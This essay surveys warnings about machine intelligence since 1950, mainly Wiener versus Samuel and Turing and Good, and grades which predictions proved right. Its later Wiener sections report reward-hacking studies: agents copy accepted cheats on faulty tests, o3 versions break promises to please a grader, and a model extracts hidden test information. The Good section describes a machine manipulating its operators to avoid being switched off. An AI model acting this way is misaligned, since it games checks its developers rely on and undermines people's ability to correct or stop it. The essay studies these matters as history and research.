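# Early warnings about machine intelligence since 1950: how they were received and which proved right

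## What counts as a warning, and how to tell whether it was right

Since about 1950, people have publicly warned that thinking machines would cause a particular harm or develop in a harmful way. Mathematicians and philosophers made many of the early warnings, and activists, computer scientists and employees of AI companies made later ones. Critics, who often worked in the field, called many of these warnings silly or premature, and some of the warnings now look accurate. Did the critics reject them because of their own positions, or would a disinterested judge at the time have rejected them too?

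The worry is older than the computer. In an 1863 letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world" and urged his readers to destroy every one of them. Later writers cite him as the precedent, and the blogger lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists him first in a timeline of arguments about AI as a catastrophic risk.

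### Artificial intelligence from 1956 to 2026

How a warning sounded depended on what machines could do when somebody made it, and that changed several times.

Artificial intelligence took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in summer 1956. The four organisers, including John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, had proposed that ten men could make "a significant advance" in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves. They were wrong by decades, but Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, think the proposal would have looked like the most reliable estimate available in 1955, because the organisers had direct experience of what computers could and could not do.

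Muehlhauser (2016), who read several histories of AI and traced many old predictions to their sources, puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. Around 1973 the American defence research agency DARPA cut its spending on AI, and the British government stopped funding AI research at all but two universities. Histories of the field disagree about how bad this slump was, and one dates the start of a boom to as early as 1975. By the early 1980s companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow job. By 1986, one that helped Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computers was saving the firm an estimated $40 million a year. But expert systems were expensive to maintain and of little use outside their narrow jobs, and in the late 1980s funding fell sharply again.

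In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal weights. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, soon displaced most rival methods. In 2020 the company OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model. Language models learn to predict the next word of a text, and large enough ones can answer questions and write prose on most subjects. Their progress in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts, according to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence.

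By late 2026 these models were producing original research. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem for which nobody could predict when a solution would come. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists other results from testing the company's newest models, including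 solutions to two open problems in black hole physics.

Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported that, after the Riemann proof, some people wondered whether advanced superintelligence had begun. Superintelligence here means a machine that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task. Many of the gravest warnings concern what such a machine would do once it existed, and nobody can yet tell whether that part of them is right.

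### The filtering claim

People who complain that institutions would not listen may mean either of two things, and evidence for one does little to support the other. Both complaints concern people with an institutional position, meaning a post in a university, company, government or professional body whose income, funding or standing depends on the field in question.

The weak form of the filtering claim is that institutions under-react to warnings in general. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, as saying that history is full of catastrophic risks that people minimised and ignored, including Chernobyl and the Titanic. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the former journalist Dylan Matthews (2026) withdraws his earlier dismissal of AI risk and makes the milder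 claim that institutions predict less well than he had assumed, or have less reason to try. If the weak form is true, one would expect slow and limited responses to mistaken and accurate warnings alike. Ordinary inertia would be enough to explain them, without anyone filtering the warnings.

Even the weak form is harder to establish than it sounds. Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, points out that research on foreign policy and intelligence has concentrated on under-reaction, and that nobody knows whether under-reaction or over-reaction is more common. One of his examples of over-reaction is the response to the 2009 swine flu. The World Health Organization correctly judged the probable spread of the virus but was slow to recognise and announce that it was no more lethal than ordinary flu, and many countries over-reacted.

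The strong form of the claim is that people in institutional positions reject accurate structural forecasts (predictions of a mechanism or direction, without a date) more often than mistaken ones. The post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, which is about the wider effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, comes close to this. It alleges that mistaken beliefs about the timing and danger of AI controlled the funding, and that people promoted those beliefs in public at the expense of "saner beliefs".

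If that is the general pattern, the same judges should have received accurate forecasts less favorably than mistaken ones. Judges with no stake in the field should also have been better at telling which of the same forecasts were accurate. A single rejected forecast that proved accurate doesn't establish either point, because a committee that rejected every forecast would have rejected that one too.

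Public silence can also hide some private agreement, as a reply to the same post illustrates. The commenter recalls a private talk in 2018 whose hosts, people close to Open Philanthropy, took seriously the possibility that advanced AI would arrive soon. They insisted on confidentiality because they feared that open discussion would persuade others that AI was important without persuading them that it was dangerous. If the recollection is right, an outsider who read only what the institution published would have mistaken what was at least partly a decision to keep quiet for a rejection.

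### Forecasts with and without dates

"Machines will pursue the goal as stated, not as meant" is a structural forecast, and it does not depend on the year such machines arrive. Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947) uses the same idea. Its robots, ordered to guard men from harm, end up interfering in every part of life and lobotomize people who resist.

A dated forecast names a year or a number of years. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. Anyone could check his forecast in 1967, and it was wrong. A computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, so Simon was right about the direction but his date was thirty years too early.

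Dated forecasts of human-level AI are easy to check but are weak evidence of anyone's judgement. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 of them, from a database covering 1950 to 2012, and found them little better than random guesses. Excluding forecasts for years after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' dates and 27 for non-experts'. Over a third of all the forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were made in. With guesses spread that widely, someone was bound to be nearly right, and an institution that laughed at that person would have missed very little insight. This is a good reason to rest the strong form of the filtering claim on structural forecasts.

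Structural forecasts have the opposite defect, because without a deadline a forecaster can answer every disappointment with "not yet". Armstrong and colleagues suggest extracting from such an argument the most reasonable version that evidence could refute, without exaggerating it to make it look foolish or weakening it to make it safe. They apply this to the philosopher John Lucas, who argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement that a formal system can express but cannot prove. It is unclear how anyone would test that claim, so they extract the weaker prediction that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI, which researchers can at least look for. But this prediction rules out much less than Lucas meant to.

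### Four ways a warning can fail

"They didn't listen" can mean several things. Suppose an engineer warns her company that its new system will learn to cheat on the test that measures its performance. If nobody replies, the company has ignored her. If the director replies that this is science fiction, he has dismissed the warning, meaning he has rejected it as false, silly or not worth discussing. If he grants that she could be right but tells her to come back when the system is ten times as capable, he has postponed dealing with it. If he agrees with her, puts her memo into the risk report and still ships the product on schedule, he has heard the warning but not acted on it.

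Only a dismissal bears directly on the strong form of the filtering claim, because it alone involves judging the forecast wrong. People who postpone action may judge the forecast correctly but misjudge how long the remedy takes. The last outcome may be due to money, competition, or nobody knowing what to do.

Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, similarly distinguish between warnings of war that governments ignored, disbelieved or "simply" did not act upon. They treat a warning as an attempt to persuade, and ask why some attempts work and others fail. On this view, an accurate warning can fail because its author argued it badly, a possibility the filtering claim tends to leave out.

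### How the grading works

A warning usually contains several claims, and some can be right while others are wrong. Each case therefore ends with a separate grade for each claim, as of December 2026.

| Grade | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Borne out | What the warner predicted has happened, in substance as described |
| Partly borne out | Some of it has happened, or all of it in a milder form |
| Mistaken | The date passed without the event, or the machines in question exist and behave otherwise |
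| Unresolved | The machines or conditions in question do not exist yet, or the evidence conflicts |

Simon's remark about chess contains two claims: that a computer would be champion, which is borne out, and that it would happen by 1967, which is mistaken. In the same talk he said that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Muehlhauser finds it unclear what Simon meant by this, and Simon gave no date to check it against. The claim is at most partly borne out, since the models of 2026 do a wide range of intellectual work but not yet all of it.

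There is no total score, because a total depends heavily on how the middle grade is counted. The State of AI Report, an annual investor-run review that publicly grades its own predictions, lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts. Its score is 48 per cent if only full hits count and 57 per cent if partial hits get half credit.

A warning is a false alarm if the predicted harm did not occur and no preventive action explains its absence. Without the second condition, every warning that people heeded in time to prevent the harm would count as a false alarm.

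Alongside the grades, this report gives the warner's position and the critics' stated grounds. The position matters because the filtering claim is usually about outsiders, and a warner with a chair at a leading university does not fit it well. The report gives the critics' stated grounds because their motives are mostly unrecorded, and a critic with money at stake may still have had a good argument. Armstrong and colleagues suggest a useful check against judging the person instead of the prediction, which is to imagine that somebody else wrote it, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, and see whether the verdict changes.

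### Choosing the cases

A case qualifies if it has a text attributable to a particular person or group, a documented response, and enough elapsed time to judge at least part of the warning. Requiring a response excludes warnings that nobody answered, so the nine cases will tend to make critics look more attentive than they were.

The sample deliberately includes mistaken warnings, as well as warnings that AI would fail. Many people have compiled lists of warnings in other fields that experts scorned but that proved right. Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy's book *Warnings* is one such attempt. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) complains that only small portions of it try to explain how to recognise a valuable warning and ignore the rest. Someone deciding whether to believe a warning needs that explanation, and a list of successes cannot supply it because it omits the failures that looked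 just as convincing at the time.

Hindsight makes lists of early warnings longer than they should be. According to Meyer, many of the supposed early warnings of the Rwandan genocide were vague, not credible, or not warnings at all, though writers on the genocide often describe the warnings as plentiful and high-quality.

The European Environment Agency met the same problem in a large study of environmental and health hazards. Its *Twelve late lessons* describes the questions the agency put to contributors, starting with when the first credible scientific warning came and what the responsible bodies then did or failed to do. Governments had once thought all the hazards in the study harmless. The editors noticed that cases of needless precaution were missing and invited industry representatives to send some, but received none they thought suitable.

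In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged examples of regulators acting against a danger that did not exist. They accepted only four as false alarms: the 1976 American swine flu campaign, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight. They judged the risk to be real in about a third of the 88 cases, and the evidence still too uncertain in another third.

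Four out of 88 is weaker support than it looks for the view that institutions err by doing too little, because Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if regulators had acted. They excluded alarms on which no regulator acted, such as the supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism. Those are the cases that matter for studying how institutions treat warnings, because the officials who declined to act were right. Cox (2007) also disputed the grades, objecting in *Regulatory False Positives* that the original analysis of the 88 cases used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real.

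It is also not enough to show that experts have been wrong, as they obviously have. *Disciplined iconoclasm* compares expert communities to a stock market, which constantly makes mistakes and corrects them. A dissenter passes its test if the error he removes, minus the error he adds, is more than the experts would have removed without him. Applying that test to machine intelligence requires counting the dissenters who were wrong, so the cases include the activists who told the American president in 1964 that automation was breaking the link between jobs and income, the critics who said a few years later that AI research was heading for a dead end, and the forecasters of the 2020s who expected the whole enterprise to collapse.

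## Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel, 1949 to 1964

In 1960 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a warning about machines that learn in the journal *Science*. The best evidence for his warning was a program by Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had taught a computer to play checkers. *Science* published Samuel's reply four months later.

Wiener criticized computing from within the field. He had taught at MIT since 1919 and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Samuel worked for a company that sold computers.

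### Wiener's argument

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argues that machines can go beyond "some of the limitations of their designers", which may make them dangerous as well as effective. He rejects the common objection that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. He also rejects the conclusion people draw from it, that a machine's makers can step in at any time and change what it is doing.

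Wiener's example is checkers. The simplest kind of program scores each legal move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest score. Anyone who finds a trick that beats such a program can use it every time. A learning program also keeps a record of past games. It occasionally stops playing to work out which weights would have fitted the games it won better than the games it lost, then continues with those weights. Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs are clearly better than the person who wrote them, and so have escaped that person's "completely effective control".

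This escape is limited because the loser can still switch the machine off, but Wiener argues that an off switch may not be enough. People can perhaps understand anything a machine does if they have enough time, but they may need longer than the machine takes to do it, so their criticism could be useless "until long after it is relevant". Wiener compares the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work well but who falls over because he can't sense his body's position. An operator with a working off switch has the same problem if he lacks the information to know when to use it.

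In Wiener's examples, the harm comes from machines doing what people set them to do. A bottle factory set to maximise output can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener also thought it likely that armies would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, so it would have to practise on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" in a war that destroyed the country. He drew the same lesson from W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father uses a magic charm to wish for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

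Wiener concludes that anyone who starts a process too fast to interrupt must first make certain that he has given the machine "the purpose which we really desire". Failing to do so is now called goal misspecification, which means giving a machine an objective that differs from what its makers want, so that it does harm by achieving that objective.

Wiener's last argument is weaker. He wrote that slave-owners wanted slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and many clever Greek slaves must have ended up controlling their Roman masters. He concluded that the takeover Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 comes closer as machines improve. But those slaves had wishes of their own before anyone bought them, and nothing in the account of the checkers program explains where a machine would get any. The bottle factory example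 doesn't depend on this argument, because the factory obeys perfectly.

Nearly all of this is structural forecasting. Wiener reported his friends' guess that master-level chess was 10 to 25 years away but declined to make his own, saying he was no chess expert.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the odd malfunction, puts out only what has been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from these by rules the programmer wrote. In his view, anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

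Two years later Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". But he expected computers to achieve a great deal. Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports that Samuel expected learning machines to be common within a few years, and that he also expected programs that rewrite their own rules and machines that design more powerful machines. Samuel argued that a machine could do none of this until somebody had shown it how, and that whoever did so would have to understand more than before. On this view, people's control grows along with the machine's abilities, because the same understanding produces both.

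Wiener returned to the objection in his short book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He grants that in one sense the designer has built in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence. But he argues that the designer need not have foreseen all of its new habits, and that if he had, he should have no difficulty beating it. Samuel's program beat him "rather consistently" for a considerable period. Wiener adds that Samuel was no expert at checkers and that he won again after some instruction and practice. According to Burck, the program was still beating Samuel consistently in October 1964, but Wiener's argument works on either account.

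The two men were partly arguing about different things. Samuel was talking about where a machine's behaviour comes from, and Wiener about whether anybody can predict or stop it. The father in Jacobs's story causes everything that follows his wish, but that gives him no control over it. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are also where the problem Wiener described begins. The factory derives one such intention, filling a warehouse with bottles, by rule from the owner's order to maximise output. Wiener therefore had the stronger argument about control, though Samuel was right to resist the comparison with slaves.

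Samuel allowed for one apparent exception. According to Burck, he acknowledged that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, which would act independently of them. Engineers were already experimenting with networks of artificial neurons whose connections strengthened automatically after a successful response. Samuel thought too little was known about the brain's wiring for anyone to make a reasonable copy, and he put the chance of it at about that of every American having a heart attack on the same night.

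Nobody has copied the brain, but today's language models are neural networks, and automatic training sets their weights. Companies have built very capable machines without first gaining the understanding that Samuel thought they would need. His argument that control would keep pace depended on that understanding.

### Was Wiener ignored?

Press coverage from the time suggests that Wiener did make people think about the consequences of automatic machinery, contrary to a common view. The online notebook *Norbert Wiener (1894–1964)* takes that view, saying that he wrote a great deal to make people think about them and adding, "They didn't".

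In August 1950 the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* ran a story, mostly about Wiener's forecast of mass unemployment, that opened "If Russia doesn't ruin us the robots will". The blog Afflictor reproduces it. Another newspaper ran the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil", and in 1960 a third reported that "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new* (reprinted from the newsletter Pessimists Archive) shows these last two clippings. Wiener kept a pile of magazines from the 1960s, and most of the ones pictured in Ironic Sans' *Norbert Wiener's Magazines* contain interviews with him or articles about him.

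In early 1964 Wiener received the National Medal of Science at the White House. His book *God and Golem, Inc.* later won a National Book Award. *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with him that U.S. News & World Report published on 24 February, opens with the question of whether computers might someday get the upper hand. He said there was definitely that danger "if we don't take a realistic attitude". But he attributed the danger to intellectual laziness, and said that robots taking over the earth was science fiction unless people decided to "leave it all to Tin Mike".

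The magazine also asked Robert Fano, who ran a very large computing project at MIT, whether somebody should halt computer technology before it was too late. "You can never stop these things," Fano said. He compared the technology to a river, which people can control with dams but can't keep from the sea. Fano wasn't dismissing the warning, and Wiener agreed with him on the main point, telling the same magazine that the knowledge was irreversible, like Adam and Eve's.

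Wiener died a few weeks later. The mathematician D. G. Kendall wrote in the Times obituary that Wiener had "captured the imagination of his contemporaries" to a degree unusual in his profession.

In 1949 an editor at the *New York Times* asked Wiener for an article on what "the ultimate machine age" would be like. It seems to have gone unpublished because of editorial mishandling, not suppression. Vice wrote that the *Times* "somehow fumbled the whole thing". According to Pessimists Archive, the editor rejected the first draft and asked for a second, then asked to see the first again so that the best of both could go into one piece. Wiener refused because it would take too much coordination.

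The essay, *The Machine Age* (1949), stayed among Wiener's papers at MIT until the newspaper printed excerpts more than sixty years later. It already contains the core of his 1960 argument, that machines will do what people actually ask, "not what we ought to ask them to do". The editor kept asking for more drafts, so this was not an attempt to silence Wiener, and the confusion delayed his argument by about a decade at most.

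The press reported Wiener widely, the government honoured him, and a leading expert disagreed with him in print, so his warnings were not ignored. It is harder to say whether anybody acted on them. Some of his advice was specific enough to follow. He said that nobody should let a machine decide when to start a nuclear war, and that fail-safe devices are not a sufficient precaution because they protect only against dangers that somebody has already recognised. But the learning machines of 1960 played checkers, and most of what he warned about had not yet been built.

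### What reward hacking adds

Pessimists Archive concluded in 2023 that Wiener's prophecies had not come true. By 2026 researchers had much better evidence on the central one, because they could watch machines pursue the wrong goal in controlled experiments. They call this reward hacking, which means a trained system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested 20,111 AI agents for cheating in 17 experiments. Each agent was a language model working through a task with tools, such as a file editor. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. Vaid told the agents not to write code to suit particular tests, and to write ABORT and explain if they could not do the task as specified. Agents that cheated instead wrote code that produced the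 wrong answer the faulty test required.

In most of the experiments, the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When they worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, which an automatic check marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats reduced cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

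These results fit Wiener's account, with one correction. He expected machines to be literal-minded, like the magic in fairy tales, but a literal-minded agent would have followed the plain instruction to write ABORT. The agents that cheated disobeyed that instruction to try to get a passing mark, which suggests that models, if they are literal about anything, are literal about the score.

Companies train AI models partly by reinforcement learning. An automatic grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. As long as the grader rewards the right things, a model that is aiming for a high score looks the same as one that is doing what its developers intend. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI designed an experiment to tell the two apart. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and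 colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model opposing false beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task where they had to choose between finishing it and keeping an explicit promise.

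The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even against the wishes of the company's leadership. The early version's behavior depended much less on what the grader wanted. The trend did not appear on every task that Højmark and colleagues tried. The invented documents may also have made the models more honest in general, since the early version broke its promise less often after reading either set than before. But that effect would not easily explain why the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

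This is close to what Wiener described. The purpose that people put into the machine was a score, the score was an imperfect copy of what they wanted, and more training made the machine better at pursuing the score. The same thing happens outside such experiments. Højmark and colleagues cite the independent evaluator METR, which found GPT-5.6 Sol slipping code into its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests.

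None of it comes near the scale of harm Wiener had in mind. The tasks were programming exercises, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Not every model behaves this way. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time.

### Where Samuel's point survives

One of Vaid's results supports Samuel's position. In the teams, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, when the shared record was empty and there was nobody to copy. Vaid traced this to a single sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not receive it.

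A person put that sentence in, people wrote the faulty tests, and people at OpenAI chose how to train o3. Samuel was right that such behavior results from human decisions, and this matters because people can change what they put in. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, may partly explain why Claude behaved so differently.

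The reassurance Samuel drew from this no longer holds. OpenAI did not intend to make a model that breaks promises to please a grader, and finding out how far training had pushed o3 in that direction took a new method and a lot of work. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the study appeared in July 2026. Wiener predicted this kind of delay, although the study examined different versions of o3 from the one the public used.

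Vaid found a version of the same problem among the agents. After an honest teammate warned the others about a cheat, 20 per cent cheated if the system had not yet labelled it, compared with 82 per cent if the system had already accepted it.

Criticism does not always come too late, because machines can criticise one another at their own speed when people can say exactly what counts as correct. Proof-checking programs, for example, verified the Riemann proof far faster than any mathematician could have read it. It is harder to say exactly what counts as correct for a bottle factory or a promise.

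| Claim | Grade, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Wiener: a learning machine can outdo its programmer in ways the programmer did not foresee | Borne out |
| Wiener: a machine will pursue the purpose put into it even where people want something else | Borne out |
| Wiener: people may understand what a machine is doing too late to prevent harm | Partly borne out |
| Wiener: intelligence and complete subservience do not go together | Unresolved |
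| Wiener: improving machines bring Butler's takeover nearer | Unresolved |
| Samuel: nothing comes out that nobody put in | Partly borne out |
| Samuel: a machine cannot do something new until a person understands how and instructs it | Mistaken |
| Samuel: artificial intelligence is no threat to man | Unresolved |

The claim about subservience is unresolved because the evidence conflicts. Further training made o3 less faithful to its developers, but Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model, followed Vaid's rule every time.

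### Did Samuel's job decide his answer?

On the face of it, this case fits the strong form of the filtering claim. Samuel, whose employer sold computers, rejected Wiener's structural forecast about them, and the forecast was largely right.

But in his 1962 article Samuel also denied that artificial intelligence would add to unemployment, and Wiener's forecast of mass unemployment has held up much worse than his account of misdirected machines. Since Samuel rejected both the good forecast and the bad one, he wasn't rejecting warnings because they were accurate. He may simply have disliked warnings about computers, which fits the weak form of the claim. Neither form fits the wider institutions very well, since *Science* printed Wiener's warning and the White House gave him a medal.

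Samuel still held his view long after leaving IBM for Stanford. Samuel (1981), commenting on an old paper of Wiener's in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, refers to Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and calls the fears "largely unjustified". Stanford also had a stake in computing, but the simplest explanation is that Samuel believed what he had written in 1960.

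Samuel also makes a fair point against Wiener, who had argued in a 1952 paper that computers would always be severely limited because their parts took up so much more room than the brain's. Samuel contrasts the calm of that paper with the alarm of the later ones, and dates Wiener's obsession to his later years. He was wrong about the date, because Wiener had ended his 1949 essay by warning that people could be humble and live well with the machines, "or we can be arrogant and die". That essay was still unpublished in the MIT archives in 1981.

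## Alan Turing and I. J. Good on machines that overtake their makers, 1951 to 1970

Wiener and Samuel argued about whether people could control a machine that beat them at checkers. Two British mathematicians, Alan Turing and I. J. Good, asked what would happen once machines were better than people at thinking in general. Turing said in 1951 that people should expect such machines to take control. From 1959, Good explained how machines might get so far ahead and guessed when it would happen. His dates were wrong, but researchers can now measure an early form of the process he described.

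Turing and Good had broken German codes together at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, where Good was Turing's chief statistician for much of the time. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that they were already discussing intelligent machines there.

### Turing's lecture

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), Turing disputed the claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you". The machine he proposed would start fairly simple and learn from experience, with a teacher choosing some of the experiences. It would keep what he called indexes of experiences, such as a list of the situations it had been in, what it had done in each and whether the result was good or bad.

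In a passage that lukeprog quotes, Turing said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He gave two reasons: the machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Good later added the idea that machines could build better machines.

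Probably few people knew the argument at first. Turing gave the talk on The '51 Society, a discussion programme that the BBC Home Service made in Manchester, where he worked at the university. The regular panellists who discussed each guest's talk included the mathematicians Max Newman and Peter Hilton and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Turing's mother, Sara, seems to have been the first to print the talk, in her 1959 biography of him, five years after his death. His typescripts are now at King's College, Cambridge.

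BBC radio broadcast a related talk by Turing, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), on 15 May and again on 3 July. In it he said that even if people could keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled as a species.

Oxford University Press's *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* argues that Turing did not mean his warning seriously and was mocking the scare stories of his day. Newspapers were predicting that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control". Turing cited Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* and joked that the pig or the rat might also supersede us. He called the danger remote, and said in 1952 that no computer would pass his test for thinking for at least 100 years.

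Turing was surely joking about the rat, but the argument alongside it could still be serious. He did call the danger remote in the May broadcast, but he added that it was "not astronomically remote" and could give us anxiety. Oxford University Press postpones planning to a time that is "far off, if it ever comes at all". This relies on progress in AI since 1952 having given no reason to doubt Turing's estimate of 100 years, but language models were conversing fluently on most subjects after about 70.

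### Good's argument, premise by premise

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur," he wrote, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought the result could be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

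Good was more cheerful in a 1962 essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. According to Barrat, he wrote that intelligent machines could make useful political and economic suggestions, which would be needed because the machines would also cause overpopulation by eliminating disease and cause unemployment by designing efficient robots.

The full argument is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It runs roughly as follows:

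1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

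The argument depends mostly on the second premise, that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed everyone at law, medicine and chess but could not design machines would be extremely useful, though it would stay only as intelligent as its makers had built it. The premise is also very hard to deny, since engineers clearly use their intellects to design machines.

The first three steps of Good's argument guarantee only one better machine, though Barrat calls the argument a proof. An intelligence explosion also requires each machine to improve on the last by enough, and soon enough, and Good doesn't show that this would happen.

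The standard objection to Good's argument is that returns may diminish. Suppose the first machine adds 10 points of ability to its successor, that one adds 5 to the next, and the gain keeps halving. The total gain will never reach 20 points, however many machines follow. If each generation instead doubles in ability and takes half as long to build as the one before, starting with a year, every later generation arrives within two years. Both cases satisfy Good's premises. Which is closer to the truth depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find, and on how much progress depends on things that intelligence alone can't supply, such as computers to run experiments on.

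The mathematician John von Neumann had said something similar in 1949, that below a critical level of complexity automata produce only simpler automata, while above it the process "can become explosive". lukeprog treats this as a precursor of Good's idea. Von Neumann's claim is more careful than Good's "unquestionably" because it makes the explosion conditional on crossing a threshold.

Good answered an objection from the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. This is a fair answer to Bowden, but Good seems to have had no basis for the factor of two.

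Good made a better guess about what the machine would be made of. In 1965, unlike Samuel, Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", as the leading models of 2026 do. He was less right in thinking that people would first need to understand more about the brain or human thought. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

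### Docility and the off switch

Good's proviso about docility is circular. People would learn how to control the machine by asking it, which only works if it is already under enough control to answer honestly. In 1982 he proposed much the same thing for ethics. He reasoned that, since philosophers had made so little progress in 2,500 years, one possible approach was to build the machine first and ask it to solve their problems.

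By 1970 Good had thought harder about what a machine that was not docile might do. Some people had suggested being ready to cut off its power. In a passage that lukeprog reproduces, Good replied that the machine could recommend who its operators should be. It could have them paid well and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, then replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and later, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people should watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

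Wiener had worried that the person at the switch would not know when to use it. Good's operators may know when to use it but not want to, and the machine gets its way by giving advice, without using force until late in the story. Good doesn't explain why the machine would mind being switched off. This gap matters less than the similar one in Wiener's argument about slaves, since being switched off makes almost any goal harder for a machine to achieve. That argument is more typical of later writers, though, and Good didn't make it here.

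He did not think a takeover was the worst possible outcome, either. If machines can't be conscious, a world of them without people would have zero value, and he thought many human societies had been worse than that.

### The dates, and the association that Good wanted

| When Good wrote | When he expected an ultraintelligent machine |
|---|---|
| 1962 | 1978, reportedly |
| 1965 | More probably than not, within the twentieth century |
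| 1970 | About 1994, plus or minus ten years |

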